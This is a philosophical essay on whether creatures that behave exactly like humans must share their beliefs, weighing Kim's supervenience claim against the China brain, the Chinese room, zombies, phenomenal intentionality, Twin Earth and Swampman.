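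Kim could try to keep both claims by limiting supervenience to creatures that are possible under our laws of nature. Shieber's calculation suggests that none of these is a look-up machine. Kim's claim would then be that, under our laws, anything that behaves exactly as Jones does has inner states that play the same roles as Jones's beliefs. This is consistent and perhaps true, but Shieber's argument about storage doesn't establish it, because that argument excludes only look-up machines. The two umbrella devices behave alike but are organised differently, and anyone could build them from a few cheap parts. For all Shieber has shown, creatures as complicated as humans could differ in a similar way.

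The restriction also undermines Kim's argument. His most promising idea was that denying beliefs to a behavioural duplicate is incoherent. But someone who excludes the look-up machine because the universe is too small for it has admitted that the description of the machine is coherent.

In a footnote to his paper, Block supposes that, under our laws of nature, all and only the things with the capacity for sensible conversation are intelligent. He thinks it is obviously wrong to treat this as a basic law. Intelligence also can't simply be the capacity, because then nothing could have one without the other, even in a world with different laws. The remaining possibility is that some mechanism explains the connection. For example, perhaps only a certain cognitive structure can give a creature the capacity. In that case, Block says, we should identify intelligence with the structure.

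Kim could accept this, since he wants beliefs to be inner causes. But he would then be using a functional theory of belief, together with some physics, to explain why belief goes along with behaviour in our world. His original argument was meant to start from supervenience on behaviour and conclude with the functional theory.

### Whether the right organisation is enough

Even if beliefs require inner states that play the right roles, such states might not be enough for belief. In *The China Brain*, an extract from "Troubles with Functionalism", Block (1978) imagines a body that looks like yours but has a group of little men in its head. They watch a bank of lights connected to the sense organs and press buttons that control the muscles. A card on the wall shows the current state. Each man has one simple task. For example, if the card shows G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button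 191 and changes the card to M. Together their tasks make up a machine table that describes you, so the system is your functional duplicate.

In a larger version, the government of China gives each of a billion citizens a radio and one of these simple tasks. Satellites display the current state, and radio links connect the population to an artificial body. For an hour, China has the functional organisation of one person's mind. One objection is that this system would work too slowly to hold a conversation or play bridge. Block replies that we could meet intelligent beings who looked almost motionless to us, and learn from time-lapse films that they were talking to one another.

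These systems match us in function as well as behaviour. If they have no beliefs, then belief isn't defined by the job it does, and even Kim's more cautious premise from 2005 is false. Block says there is an initial doubt about whether they have any mental states, especially qualia. He argues that functionalism has a bizarre consequence and that functionalists need to give us a reason to accept it, but he doesn't claim to have proved that the systems lack mental states or qualia.

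The doubt seems much weaker for belief than for qualia. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think people deny that the nation of China has a mind mainly because it is too spread out to picture as one thing. A clever creature the size of a microbe, travelling through a human brain, might see only widely separated objects exchanging meaningless signals and conclude that there was no intelligence there either. They also note that people who use the example against functionalist accounts of consciousness sometimes grant that the system has beliefs and desires. After all, it makes its artificial body act on its surroundings in what looks like a purposeful, informed way.

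According to Ian Phillips's review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, Michael Tye is sure that a system of this kind isn't conscious, because he thinks it is essentially the same as a large corporation. But he also thinks that corporations such as Apple and Google literally have minds. In his 1981 paper, Block says that some systems run by little men are intelligent. He adds that we are justified in calling other such systems unintelligent because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among ours, which is close to what a functionalist would say.

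One of Block's arguments about qualia is also hard to extend to belief. He says that the best explanation of the artificial body's screams is that its designers made it to mimic us, so the screams are no evidence of pain. But suppose the body leaves its umbrella at home on Monday and takes it on Tuesday. The designers' intentions explain why the body is organised like a human, but they don't explain the difference between the two days. To explain that, we have to say that it heard rain on Tuesday, which put it in a certain state, and that it was also in a state that usually makes it avoid getting wet. A functionalist will say that these two states are a belief and a desire.

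How much the example proves also depends on how closely the system's organisation resembles ours. As Phillips explains, it might match us only in the causes and effects that everyday psychology recognises, or it might match everything in a finished scientific psychology. If it matches only the everyday causes and effects, a functionalist could say that the nation of China has no beliefs because its detailed processing is too unlike ours. The functionalist can't give this reply if each citizen does the job of one neuron and the whole population reproduces a particular brain. It is then hard to say what the system lacks that a believer needs, unless the answer is conscious experience.

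## The view that belief requires consciousness

Someone might accept that a duplicate behaves as we do, and even that its inner states have the right causes and effects, but still say that it has no beliefs, because it has no experiences. Suppose you smell gas and realise that you left the hob on. A creature without experience could sniff, run downstairs and turn the same knob. On this view, it would not have had your thought, or would have had it only in a derivative sense, as a map is about a town only because people read it that way.

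This view is based on the theory of phenomenal intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016, revised May 2026) describes a strong and a moderate version. The strong version holds that experience constitutes every intentional state. The moderate version, which most defenders hold, allows other intentional states as long as they get their aboutness at least partly from experience. Many philosophers think words get their meanings from speakers' intentions in a similar way.

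Belief might require actual consciousness or only the potential for it. A woman in dreamless sleep isn't conscious of anything, yet most people would say she still believes that her train leaves at nine. She loses this belief when she falls asleep if beliefs have to be conscious, but keeps it if they only have to be capable of becoming conscious, because she would judge that the train leaves at nine if she woke up and thought about it. A zombie, a physical duplicate of a human being with no experience at all, fails both requirements.

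Neither requirement by itself conflicts with the claim that beliefs supervene on behaviour. If anything that behaved as we do had to have the same experiences as us, beliefs could depend on experience and still supervene on behaviour. Some functionalists could accept this, because they define experience, like belief, by its functional role. Kim can't, because he doesn't define qualia functionally.

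### From the Chinese Room to the connection principle

In 1980 Searle introduced the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which he answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. He argued that a computer running the same program would understand no more than he does. Both work only with the shapes of symbols, and the shapes don't determine what the symbols mean.

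Some critics answered that the program needs a body. If a computer inside a robot received pictures from a camera and controlled the robot's arms, its symbol for rice might come to mean rice, because the robot could find rice and cook it. The robot reply matters here because a room that only exchanges notes isn't a behavioural duplicate of anybody. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he handles now come from the camera and others work the motors, but he doesn't know this, and the symbols still mean nothing to him.

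This shows at most that Searle wouldn't understand Chinese. A functionalist can say that the beliefs belong to the whole system, as with Lin, the robot whose calculations a man in Dallas does. Searle answered such replies by saying that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and still understand nothing. But if a system that includes Searle can have beliefs that he lacks, it isn't obvious why a system inside his head couldn't have them too.

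The room also doesn't show that consciousness is what's missing. In 1980 Searle concluded that thinking requires the causal powers of a brain, whatever those are. About ten years later he linked intentionality to consciousness in his connection principle, which says that an unconscious state can be intentional only if it could in principle become conscious.

His argument for the principle starts from the fact that people think of things in particular ways. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but doesn't believe that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. Searle calls the way a state represents its object its aspectual shape. In simplified form, the argument is:

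1. Every intentional state has an aspectual shape.
2. Only conscious states and dispositions to have conscious states have aspectual shapes.
3. So every intentional state is either conscious or a disposition to have conscious states.

A functionalist will reject the second premise. If someone shouts that Superman has fallen off the roof, Lois keeps typing, but if someone shouts that Clark has, she runs downstairs. Her two ways of thinking of the man have different effects, and that may be the only difference between them. To answer this, Searle has to show that causes and effects never determine how a creature is thinking of something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Van Gulick also objects that Searle builds consciousness into the notion of aspectual shape.

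### Whether experience fixes what a thought is about

In *The Intentionality of Phenomenology and the Phenomenology of Intentionality*, Terence Horgan and John Tienson (2002) argue against what they call separatism, the view that the felt and intentional sides of the mind are independent. The encyclopedia cites Kim as a separatist.

Horgan and Tienson argue that experience is already about things. When you see a red pen on a table, the red looks like a property of the pen, and the pen looks to be at a certain place in the room. They also argue that conscious thoughts have a feel of their own. "Visiting relatives can be boring" can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. The words may sound the same in your head each time, but according to Horgan and Tienson the two thoughts feel different. Such thoughts don't need words, either. A cook who is deep in conversation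 may reach for a whisk because she thinks it is in the drawer, without saying so even to herself.

Horgan and Tienson then ask you to imagine a phenomenal duplicate, a creature whose whole stream of experience is exactly like yours. It might be a brain in a vat. When you see a picture hanging crooked, the duplicate has the same experience, which is accurate only if there is a crooked picture in front of it. It also has the same feeling of accepting that this is so. They find it intuitively clear that the duplicate therefore believes there is a crooked picture in front of it. It also has your experience of wondering whether to cook meatloaf for dinner, and it can go on to form beliefs about distant places and scientific theories. They conclude that phenomenal duplicates must share much of the content of their thoughts, though those thoughts may be about different individuals if their surroundings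 differ.

Even if this argument succeeds, it shows only that experience is enough for belief, not that belief requires it. Inheriting a fortune is enough to make someone rich, but people also get rich in other ways. The argument therefore leaves open the possibility that a zombie has beliefs because its inner states function in the right way.

A functionalist can also question whether the experience alone is enough for belief. *Horgan and Tienson on Phenomenology and Intentionality*, a blog post, accepts that the experience represents a crooked picture, but only because it plays whatever role is needed to represent one. The duplicate's experience does have a role in its mental life, since it may lead, for instance, to the experience of fetching a spirit level and checking. If we took away all such connections and left only a momentary feeling, it would be much less clear that the duplicate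 believed anything.

People also disagree about how thoughts feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Robert Wilson, who tried thinking that George Bush was President and had images of one of Bush's speeches. After a short break, Wilson had the same thought again and noticed none. Defenders can reply that different feels can give thoughts the same content. But this reply doesn't account for people who say they find no feel in their thoughts beyond words, images and emotions.

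If experience does fix the content of beliefs, Kim has a problem even with duplicates who are fully conscious. Ines and Tom could behave exactly alike even though tomatoes look to Ines the way grass looks to Tom. On Horgan and Tienson's view, colour experiences represent objects as having the colours they seem to have. So when Ines and Tom look at a tomato and accept what they see, they seem to form beliefs that ascribe different colours to it. Kim can answer that both believe the tomato has the colour that ripe tomatoes and stop lights share, but he then has to deny that the feel of a colour experience contributes to the content of the resulting belief.

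The argument from determinacy tries to show that belief needs experience. Suppose Amy has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit Saul Kripke's "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. We can't rule out every such alternative by asking her about larger numbers, because some are so large that she would die before she finished the sum. Yet surely she means addition. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality argue that nothing about her behaviour, her brain or her surroundings settles this, so her experience must. Similarly, Horgan and Tienson say that thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about collections of undetached rabbit parts, W. V. Quine's famous rival interpretation.

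Woodward goes further, arguing that theories based on causes and effects fail to predict determinate content because causal relations can't by themselves make one thing be about another. Kim denies something close to this, so the claim won't persuade him without an argument that experience does better than causal relations.

It is hard to see how a feeling could determine what Amy means. Whatever she feels when she thinks of addition, she feels now, but it would have to determine the right answers to sums that nobody will ever do. Kripke considered the idea that meaning addition is a special kind of experience, and rejected it for roughly this reason. Adam Pautz, who is sympathetic to phenomenal intentionality, worries instead that the argument leads to dualism. If the physical facts don't determine content but experience does, then experience must be something over and above the physical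 facts. A physicalist will regard that as a reason to reject one of the argument's premises.

There also seem to be unconscious states with definite contents. Declan Smithies thinks that belief depends on consciousness but rejects the argument from determinacy on empirical grounds in *The Mental Lives of Zombies* (2012). In the Titchener illusion, people misjudge the size of a coin by eye but open their fingers to the right width when they reach for it. On one influential account, a visual pathway that produces conscious experience misrepresents the coin's size, while another pathway guides the hand through a state that represents the true size but contributes nothing to how the coin looks.

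Horgan and George Graham suggest that unconscious states of this kind still depend on consciousness because they belong to a network that includes conscious states. Smithies replies that some of these states help control behaviour without helping to explain any experience. Bees and desert ants may also have perceptual states that guide them around their surroundings, and nobody knows whether they are conscious. These examples make it doubtful that all aboutness comes from experience. But states that guide a hand aren't beliefs, so belief might still require consciousness.

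### What a zombie believes

Smithies compares three positions by asking whether we can coherently conceive of a creature that matches us functionally but has no experience, and whether such a creature could have beliefs.

| Position | Functional duplicate without experience conceivable? | Such a duplicate with beliefs conceivable? |
|---|---|---|
| We define experience by its role in thought | No | No |
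| We define belief by its links to experience | Yes | No |
| Belief and experience are independent | Yes | Yes |

Kim is closest to the last position. If a zombie is conceivable, his account implies that it believes whatever we believe, because it has states with the same causes and effects as ours and belief requires nothing more.

Seager, in *Are Zombies Logically Possible?*, works out some consequences of crediting zombies with beliefs, though he isn't sure that we should. If you give a zombie tea and then coffee, it will tell you how differently they taste. Its beliefs about the drinks may be true, but its beliefs about its own experiences are false, because it has none. If the zombie suddenly acquired experiences, those beliefs would become true, and even become knowledge, without any physical change. Seager finds this weird but not contradictory.

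One might doubt that a zombie could have any beliefs about experience. Seager points out that blind people have the concept of visual experience, but they have other experiences of their own and can talk to people who see. In a world that contained only zombies, nobody would have had an experience for the word "experience" to refer to. A zombie's remarks about the taste of coffee might then express no belief about taste, or a belief about some state of its brain. The case of the X-worlder and his pain-free neighbour already suggested that Kim should make an exception for beliefs about one's own sensations, and this gives him another reason to do so. The exception wouldn't cover a zombie's belief that the coffee is in the cupboard.

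A defender of phenomenal intentionality denies that the zombie has even that belief. The zombie goes to the cupboard because of a state that normally results from seeing coffee there, but on this view, nothing in the zombie presents the cupboard or the coffee to it. As formulated in the encyclopedia, the theory covers only actual intentional states, so it leaves open whether a merely possible creature could have intentional states of some other kind. A critic using zombies against Kim needs the stronger claim that no creature could have beliefs without experience.

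Smithies takes an intermediate position. He thinks zombies have intentional states, because these explain how their behaviour fits their surroundings. But he thinks they have no beliefs, because he defines beliefs as dispositions to make conscious judgements, and takes two beliefs to be the same if they would lead to judgements that feel the same. He supports this definition with an argument about rationality:

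1. Beliefs play a rational role, which means roughly that they can be justified and can justify other beliefs.
2. Intentional states play a rational role only if they are conscious or have contents that could figure in conscious states.
3. So beliefs are tied to consciousness.

The hand-guiding state in the Titchener illusion fits this view well. It affects what the person does, but it doesn't seem to give her a reason to conclude that the coin is small. However, its information is also unavailable to her for reasoning or speech, and a functionalist can say that this is why it plays no rational role.

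The zombie is a harder case for Smithies because its belief-like states do combine in reasoning. It checks the weather forecast, notices that the forecast is a week old and looks for a newer one. In *Book Symposium*, Raleigh asks what experience can cause or explain in us if our zombies match us in all causes and effects. Smithies credits zombies with representations because doing so is scientifically useful, and Raleigh asks whether this is also a reason to credit them with rationality. Smithies can reply that being rational takes more than producing the right next state. But then the difference between us and zombies has no effect on how anyone reasons, and someone who doesn't already think that belief requires consciousness has little reason to accept that there is such a difference.

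### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

Most of a person's beliefs are standing beliefs, which she has even when she isn't thinking about them. Galen Strawson, David Pitt and Angela Mendelovici deny that these are intentional states. On their view, a sleeping woman is only disposed to have thoughts about her train. Searle says instead that the disposition is an intentional state, which gets its content from the conscious thoughts it would produce. Since both sides agree that she has the disposition, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that their dispute may be partly about words.

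In *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, Overgaard and Salice (2019) argue for the link with conscious thought without relying on a theory of aboutness. To believe something is to take it to be true. Suppose a man is awake and alert, his memory is working well, and he carefully considers whether his brother is honest. If it would never seem true to him in such circumstances that his brother is honest, he doesn't take it to be true, so he doesn't believe it.

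They also argue that behavioural dispositions can't explain what it is to take something to be true. In an example they borrow from William Alston, a military commander has no reliable information about the enemy but has to act. He assumes that the enemy has taken a nearby hill and gives orders accordingly. A commander who believed that the enemy had taken the hill might give the same orders.

The two commanders behave alike for a while, but they aren't behavioural duplicates. If someone offered each of them a bet on where the enemy was, or an easy way to find out before committing troops, they would probably respond differently. The example counts against identifying belief with the behaviour it produces on a particular occasion, but not against the claim that belief supervenes on all of a creature's dispositions.

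The argument from taking something to be true also needs another step to exclude zombies. A zombie can consider a question and arrive at a state that it uses in reasoning, speech and action. Block calls a state access-conscious if its content is available for such uses, and phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Overgaard and Salice argue that access consciousness isn't enough, because information can be available without anyone accessing it. This is true, but a functionalist can distinguish available information from information that a creature is currently using, without mentioning experience. Overgaard and Salice admit that they haven't ruled out every alternative to phenomenal consciousness.

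Unconscious beliefs that conflict with a person's conscious judgements are harder for this view to explain. Christopher Peacocke's example is an academic who sincerely judges that foreign degrees are as good as domestic ones, but whose votes on a hiring committee consistently favour candidates with domestic degrees. It is natural to say that she really believes foreign degrees are worse. Smithies replies that she may have inconsistent beliefs if she would judge foreign degrees inferior in some other setting, such as the pub. If she would never judge this in any setting, he denies that she believes it and says her fault is that her actions don't follow her beliefs.

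That reply saves the theory, but accepting it means giving up an explanation that people ordinarily find useful. If her votes also changed when she learned where a candidate had studied, and she looked harder for flaws in applications from abroad, "she thinks foreign degrees are worse" would explain the whole pattern. On Schwitzgebel's account, she matches the stereotype for the belief in some respects and not others. That seems to describe her better than a firm yes or no about whether she has the belief.

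Repressed beliefs are less of a problem. Overgaard and Salice suggest that repression might keep a disposition to judge from showing itself, just as packing can keep a fragile glass from breaking. Repression might instead remove the disposition whenever the person starts to consider the matter. Overgaard and Salice would then say that the belief temporarily disappears.

They also use the link with consciousness to exclude states that nobody would ordinarily call beliefs. An English speaker can hear that "Many times have I told him" is grammatical and that "My phone is cheaper than the one have you" is not. Some state in her presumably contains information about the rule for reversing subject and verb. But if you told her the rule, it wouldn't seem true to her until she had worked it out from examples. A grammarian would recognise it at once, so on this view only the grammarian believes it.

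Recent work has mostly tried to explain more exactly how experience produces content. The encyclopedia lists Ben White's structuralist theory of 2026 among those on which experience grounds intentional states without being identical to them. It also cites a 2025 paper by David Bourget among works arguing that the feel of thought is too thin to supply all the content we ascribe to thought. On Bourget's view, many thoughts get their contents through their connections with experiences. This would explain why Wilson found so little when he looked for a feeling, but it makes the theory depend more on how states are connected, which functionalists already emphasized. A zombie's states would have all the same connections to one another, but the zombie would have no experiences for them to connect to.

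Uriah Kriegel's theory would more readily allow that the zombie has beliefs. He thinks a non-conscious state has a derived content if an ideal interpreter, who is perfectly rational and knows all the relevant facts, would ascribe that content to it. The interpreter's experiences then supply the content. If an ideal interpreter would ascribe a belief about coffee to the zombie to explain why it goes to the cupboard, the zombie has that belief in the derived sense, although it has no experiences of its own.

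### What is left once the job is described

Dualists can object to Kim without mentioning zombies. Madell rejects the expectation that materialists will eventually produce a functional account of intentionality. A dualist might support him by arguing that a person who is thinking about Paris has Paris in mind now, while a functional description of her thought lists its typical causes and effects, some of which are in the past and others of which may never happen. It seems odd that her thought should be about Paris now because of what it would make her say at a ticket office next week.

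Kim can reply that the state playing this role is also present here and now, even though we identify it by its usual causes and effects. Similarly, a key lying in a drawer fits a certain lock, and its present shape explains why it would turn that lock. The dualist will object that the thinker is aware of Paris, while a key isn't aware of anything. Kim might then treat this awareness as one more feeling, to be included with the qualia he already exempts. The thought's role would still make it about Paris rather than Rome.

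Kim and the defenders of phenomenal intentionality disagree mainly about whether awareness and aboutness can be separated in this way. Both can agree that a description of what a thought of Paris does leaves out how the thought feels. Kim says that it leaves out nothing else, whereas his opponents say that it also leaves out what makes the thought about Paris. Kim's claim is easier to accept for standing beliefs, which have no feel to leave out, than for a sudden realisation that the hob is on.

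David Chalmers, who thinks zombies are conceivable, suggests a way to make the dispute less about words. Even if our concept of belief involves consciousness, we could remove that part and speak of "pseudobelief", which would still largely explain what people do. Smithies reports that Chalmers recommends listing the roles we want belief to play and asking which states can play them, without worrying much about which states we should call beliefs. We could predict whether a creature will take an umbrella just as well from a pseudobelief about the rain as from a belief.

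The answer also matters to Kim because of his exclusion argument. By that argument, a mental property that can't be reduced to a physical one causes nothing. If whether a belief is about rain or snow depends on something irreducible in experience, then its being about rain doesn't help explain why anyone picks up an umbrella. An opponent can reject the exclusion principle, as Melnyk does, and say that beliefs depend on experience but still cause behaviour.

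## The view that belief depends on surroundings and history

Externalism is the view that what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's surroundings, or on what the believer has come across in the past. If this is true, two people could match in behaviour, inner processing and everything they feel, and still believe different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content*, philosophers usually argue for the view by imagining duplicates in different environments and finding a belief that only one of them has.

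### Same movements, different surroundings

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam describes Twin Earth, a distant planet almost exactly like ours, where people speak what sounds like English. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it is a different compound, whose long formula Putnam shortens to XYZ. He imagines a man called Oscar on Earth in 1750, before chemists on either planet could tell the two liquids apart, and a counterpart on Twin Earth. The two men have the same appearance, feelings and silent monologues, and only the liquid differs. Putnam concludes that Oscar's word "water" applies to H2O and his twin's to XYZ, although neither man has heard of either formula.

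Putnam's reason is that when Oscar points to a glass and says "this is water", he means the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as the stuff his neighbours usually call water. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid takes chemistry. If a barrel of XYZ had turned up in London in 1750, Oscar would have wrongly called it water.

Stich's *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* (1978) extends this conclusion from words to beliefs. Suppose that in 1700 a man hears from someone he trusts that lizards dissolve in water, and his twin on Twin Earth hears a story that sounds just the same. The man's belief is false, but his twin's is true, because Twin Earth has lizards that dissolve in XYZ. It is hard to see how a true belief and a false one could be the same belief.

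The twins are behavioural duplicates, since each would respond to the same sights, sounds and tastes with the same movements. They can't quite be physical duplicates, because human bodies are mostly water. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this problem. He can't tell an elm from a beech, but he still means elms by "elm" because he relies on people who can tell them apart. On a Twin Earth where the two words are swapped, a molecule-for-molecule copy of him would mean beeches by "elm".

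Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes a thought experiment that changes only how other people use a word. A man who has had arthritis for years, and knows a good deal about it, comes to fear that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, since arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts this. Burge then imagines the man living exactly the same life up to the moment when he tells the doctor his fear. He has the same body, sensations, movements and dispositions, and he hears and says the same words. But this time doctors and dictionaries use "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including the one in his thigh, so what he says about his thigh may well be true. Burge concludes that in this second life the man has no beliefs about arthritis, because he has never picked up the idea of it.

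Burge's patient gives up his claim when the doctor corrects him. This is evidence against the objection that in both lives he has his own private idea of arthritis, is right about his thigh, and is mistaken only about English. Someone with a private idea would say that he had used the wrong word but still had the same disease in his thigh as in his wrists. In both lives the patient is disposed to accept such correction. So his behaviour may determine that he defers to experts, while his surroundings determine which experts he has and what they mean.

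Not every belief depends on surroundings in this way. In the talk *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice*, Jackman supposes that all magenta things on Earth have one surface texture and all magenta things on Twin Earth have another. A visitor from Earth who called a Twin Earth coat magenta wouldn't be mistaken, because people care about how a colour looks, not the texture behind it. Jackman thinks the same is true of toasters that work on different principles but still make toast. Oscar and his twin could therefore have different beliefs about water but the same beliefs about magenta coats.

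### Swampman

In "Knowing One's Own Mind", a 1986 lecture published the next year, Davidson imagines a duplicate of himself with no past. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write articles on philosophy. Once it gets home, it has the same body, dispositions and surroundings as Davidson had, and only its history is different. Davidson says that Swampman can't recognise friends it has never met, and can't mean anything by "house" because it never learned the word. He doesn't see how it could have any thoughts.

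Davidson's verdict goes much further than Putnam's. Oscar and his twin both have many beliefs, so they are a problem only for the claim that behavioural duplicates have the same beliefs. If Davidson is right, Swampman is also a counterexample to the claim that every behavioural duplicate of an active human has at least some intentional states.

Swampman may be physically impossible. Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, reports that biologists laugh at the story, because large organic molecules don't form when someone throws their parts together. But Kim wrote in 1982 that an exact replica of a person is consistent with all known laws of nature. Even if Swampman is physically impossible, that protects only a version of Kim's claim limited to worlds with our laws. Read and Allesøe (2019), in *Why ‘Swampman’ would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson*, object that the story leaves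 its own details unexamined, above all that Swampman appears suddenly in a place where Davidson wasn't. That may be a reason to doubt that nobody would notice anything odd. But Swampman could be puzzled by where it was and still have Davidson's dispositions, since Davidson would also be puzzled if he suddenly found himself there.

### Why history might be essential

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan each have a theory of content that explains why Swampman would lack beliefs.

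Dretske starts from the way one thing can indicate another, as smoke indicates fire. Indication alone can't explain belief, because beliefs can be false and smoke from a machine at a concert isn't a mistake about fire. So he adds the idea of a function. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" misrepresents the tank because its function is to indicate how much fuel is there. As *Dretske on naturalizing the mind* summarises the view, a state that is supposed to indicate that it's dark has the content "it's dark".

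Dretske thinks that beliefs get their functions from learning, rather than from engineers as a gauge does. Suppose a certain state occurs in a puppy's brain whenever someone opens the biscuit tin. At first the state has no effect on what the puppy does. A few times the puppy happens to run to the kitchen when the state occurs, and gets a biscuit, and after that the state starts to trigger the running. It now controls the puppy's movements because of what it indicated, and this gives it the function of indicating that someone is opening the tin. If a child later causes the same state by rattling the lid of the closed tin, the puppy falsely believes that someone is opening it.

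Dretske also imagines a whirlwind that assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of his Toyota. The copy has a needle that moves with the fuel level, but the needle has no function, so if it sticks it isn't wrong about anything. States of Swampman's brain would likewise trigger suitable movements, but none of those states got this power by indicating something in the past. On Dretske's theory, Swampman has no beliefs when it first appears, though it could acquire some by learning.

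Millikan had already described an accidental double in 1984, and said that it would have "no ideas, no beliefs, no intentions", mainly because it has no ancestors. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and have offspring with hearts. The parts of the brain that form beliefs have functions for the same sort of reason. Swampman inherited its brain from nobody, so she says that thinking is no more its brain's function than making good soup for cannibals is. Swampman then has no right or wrong way to use its brain, and she infers that it thinks neither truly nor falsely, and so doesn't think.

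Millikan argues that this dispute is about which kinds a science can study, and not only about the word "think". The members of such a kind resemble one another for a good reason, so we can learn about most of them from a few. Humans are alike because they get their genes from a common pool, which natural selection keeps under steady pressure. Davidson and Swampman are alike because they have the same inner structure, so we could infer Davidson's French accent from Swampman's. But nothing connects Swampman with humans in general, so Millikan thinks no empirical science could cover both.

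This argument seems to exclude too much. Block's Martians, who write for our journals, share no ancestors with us, though their species has its own history. If they have beliefs, then belief doesn't require common ancestry with us, and Millikan's case against Swampman has to rest on her claim about purposes. That claim is more convincing for hearts than for beliefs. Suppose Swampman says that the keys are in its coat, finds the pocket empty, says "I was wrong" and tries the kitchen. We would naturally say that it made a mistake and corrected it, and it is hard to see why we should have to ask about its ancestors first.

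### Could dispositions do the work of history?

In a passage that Jackman quotes, Jerry Fodor says that denying that Swampman has thoughts is a serious embarrassment for theories that require a causal history. He holds that, roughly, a thought means whatever would cause it in nearby possible worlds. Water would cause Swampman's "water" thoughts, so they are about water, even if he has never drunk any. A drawback of this view is that Davidson and his counterpart on Twin Earth would mean the same thing by "water" if someone swapped them, contrary to what most people say about Twin Earth.

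Millikan replies that dispositions don't determine what a thought is about, because nobody has said which possible situations count. If every possible situation counts, Swampman's thoughts of Davidson's wife may be equally about a lookalike in Australia, since he would greet the lookalike just as warmly if she moved to Berkeley. If only actual encounters count, then the time when Swampman mistakes her sister for her in the garden counts too. And some thoughts, perhaps of molybdenum, may never lead to any dealings with the thing they are about. Nor does it help to count only normal conditions. A laboratory technician can tell things from a scan that other people can't, so what is normal depends on how each person's abilities developed, and Swampman's abilities have no history of development.

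This is a real difficulty for Fodor, but theories based on history have a similar one. A frog's ancestors benefited from snapping at things that were flies, food, and small, dark, moving objects, and philosophers still disagree about which of these the frog's brain state represents. Swampman's thoughts might also have content that is less definite than ours. Even if nothing determines whether it is thinking of Davidson's wife or of anyone who looks like her, it may still believe that there is a woman at the door.

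Jackman suggests that both history and dispositions matter. When we interpret people, we give more weight to how they have used a word than to how they are disposed to use it. Oscar's past uses of "water" all concerned H2O, and they outweigh his disposition to apply the word to XYZ too. Jackman points out that having no history is different from having a history with something else. Swampman has no past uses to outweigh its dispositions, so we can say that it means water from the start. Jackman then imagines the replica on an uninhabited planet 20,000 years ago. That replica couldn't think about Memphis, but he sees little reason to deny that it could think about houses and toasters.

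Jackman's compromise explains the common reactions to both stories better than Davidson's or Fodor's view does. It also fits Davidson's remark elsewhere in the lecture that Swampman "simply needs time in which to acquire a causal history". On Davidson's view, Swampman must go from having no beliefs to having a great many while behaving throughout just as Davidson would have. It is hard to say what would change enough between its first week in the house and its tenth to explain this.

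### Reaching for water

Whether Twin Earth is a counterexample to Kim's view depends on how we describe behaviour. When Oscar and his twin each lower a bucket into a well, they make the same movements, but Oscar draws water and his twin draws XYZ. If behaviour includes what people do to the things around them, the two men behave differently, so the difference in their beliefs is not a counterexample.

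In a similar example from his 1982 paper, Kim signs a cheque to pay his mortgage, and a newly made replica of him, in the same brain state, signs a blank cheque. No expert from the bank could tell the signatures apart, but the replica isn't paying off a mortgage, because it has no mortgage or bank account. Kim concludes that psychology has to explain only the basic act of moving the hand, and that the rest depends on facts outside the person.

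A defender of Kim's later claim could instead count drawing water as behaviour. But this wouldn't help with Burge's patient, who handles the same things in the same way in his actual life and in the imagined one. He also makes the same sounds in both, and counting what he means by them as behaviour would assume the difference in dispute.

A more straightforward option is to keep treating behaviour as movement and claim that beliefs supervene on behaviour, surroundings and history together. Oscar, the patient and Swampman are not counterexamples to this claim, because each differs from his duplicate in surroundings or history. To cover Burge's case, the surroundings must include the noises and movements that other people make, but not what those people mean, because then the supervenience base would already contain intentional states. In practice this means comparing whole communities or even,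 as Terence Horgan proposed, whole possible worlds. Kim observed that it is harder to tell what such a broad claim implies about particular questions. It certainly implies much less about aliens who match us movement for movement, because they come from somewhere else and have a different past.

### What a person shares with a replica

Stich draws a more worrying conclusion from such cases. His argument is roughly this:

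1. A psychology that explains behaviour should mention only properties that a person shares with an exact physical replica.
2. If one person's belief is true and another's is false, they are not the same belief.
3. A person and a replica can have corresponding beliefs of which one is true and the other false.
4. So many beliefs, as we ordinarily describe them, have no place in a psychology that explains behaviour.

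Stich calls the first premise the principle of psychological autonomy. He supports the third with several cases besides the lizards. In one, he and his replica each believe they have tasted a Château d'Yquem 1962, but the replica is a few minutes old and has never tasted wine. In another, someone freezes Stich, stores him in Iceland for a century or two and thaws him out unchanged. His beliefs that it is the twentieth century and that there are strawberry farms nearby have gone from true to false.

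The second premise is doubtful for beliefs like these. In an appendix, Stich admits that if Jones and Smith each believe that he himself will win the next presidential election, we can naturally say that they have the same belief, though at most one of them is right. Kim rejects the premise for such beliefs. If he and his replica each believe "I have two brothers", they share the property of believing oneself to have two brothers, just as two hungry people share the property of wanting to eat. His reply works well for the wine example, and a similar reply could work for beliefs about here and now. It doesn't work for the lizard example, because that belief isn't about the believer or his position.

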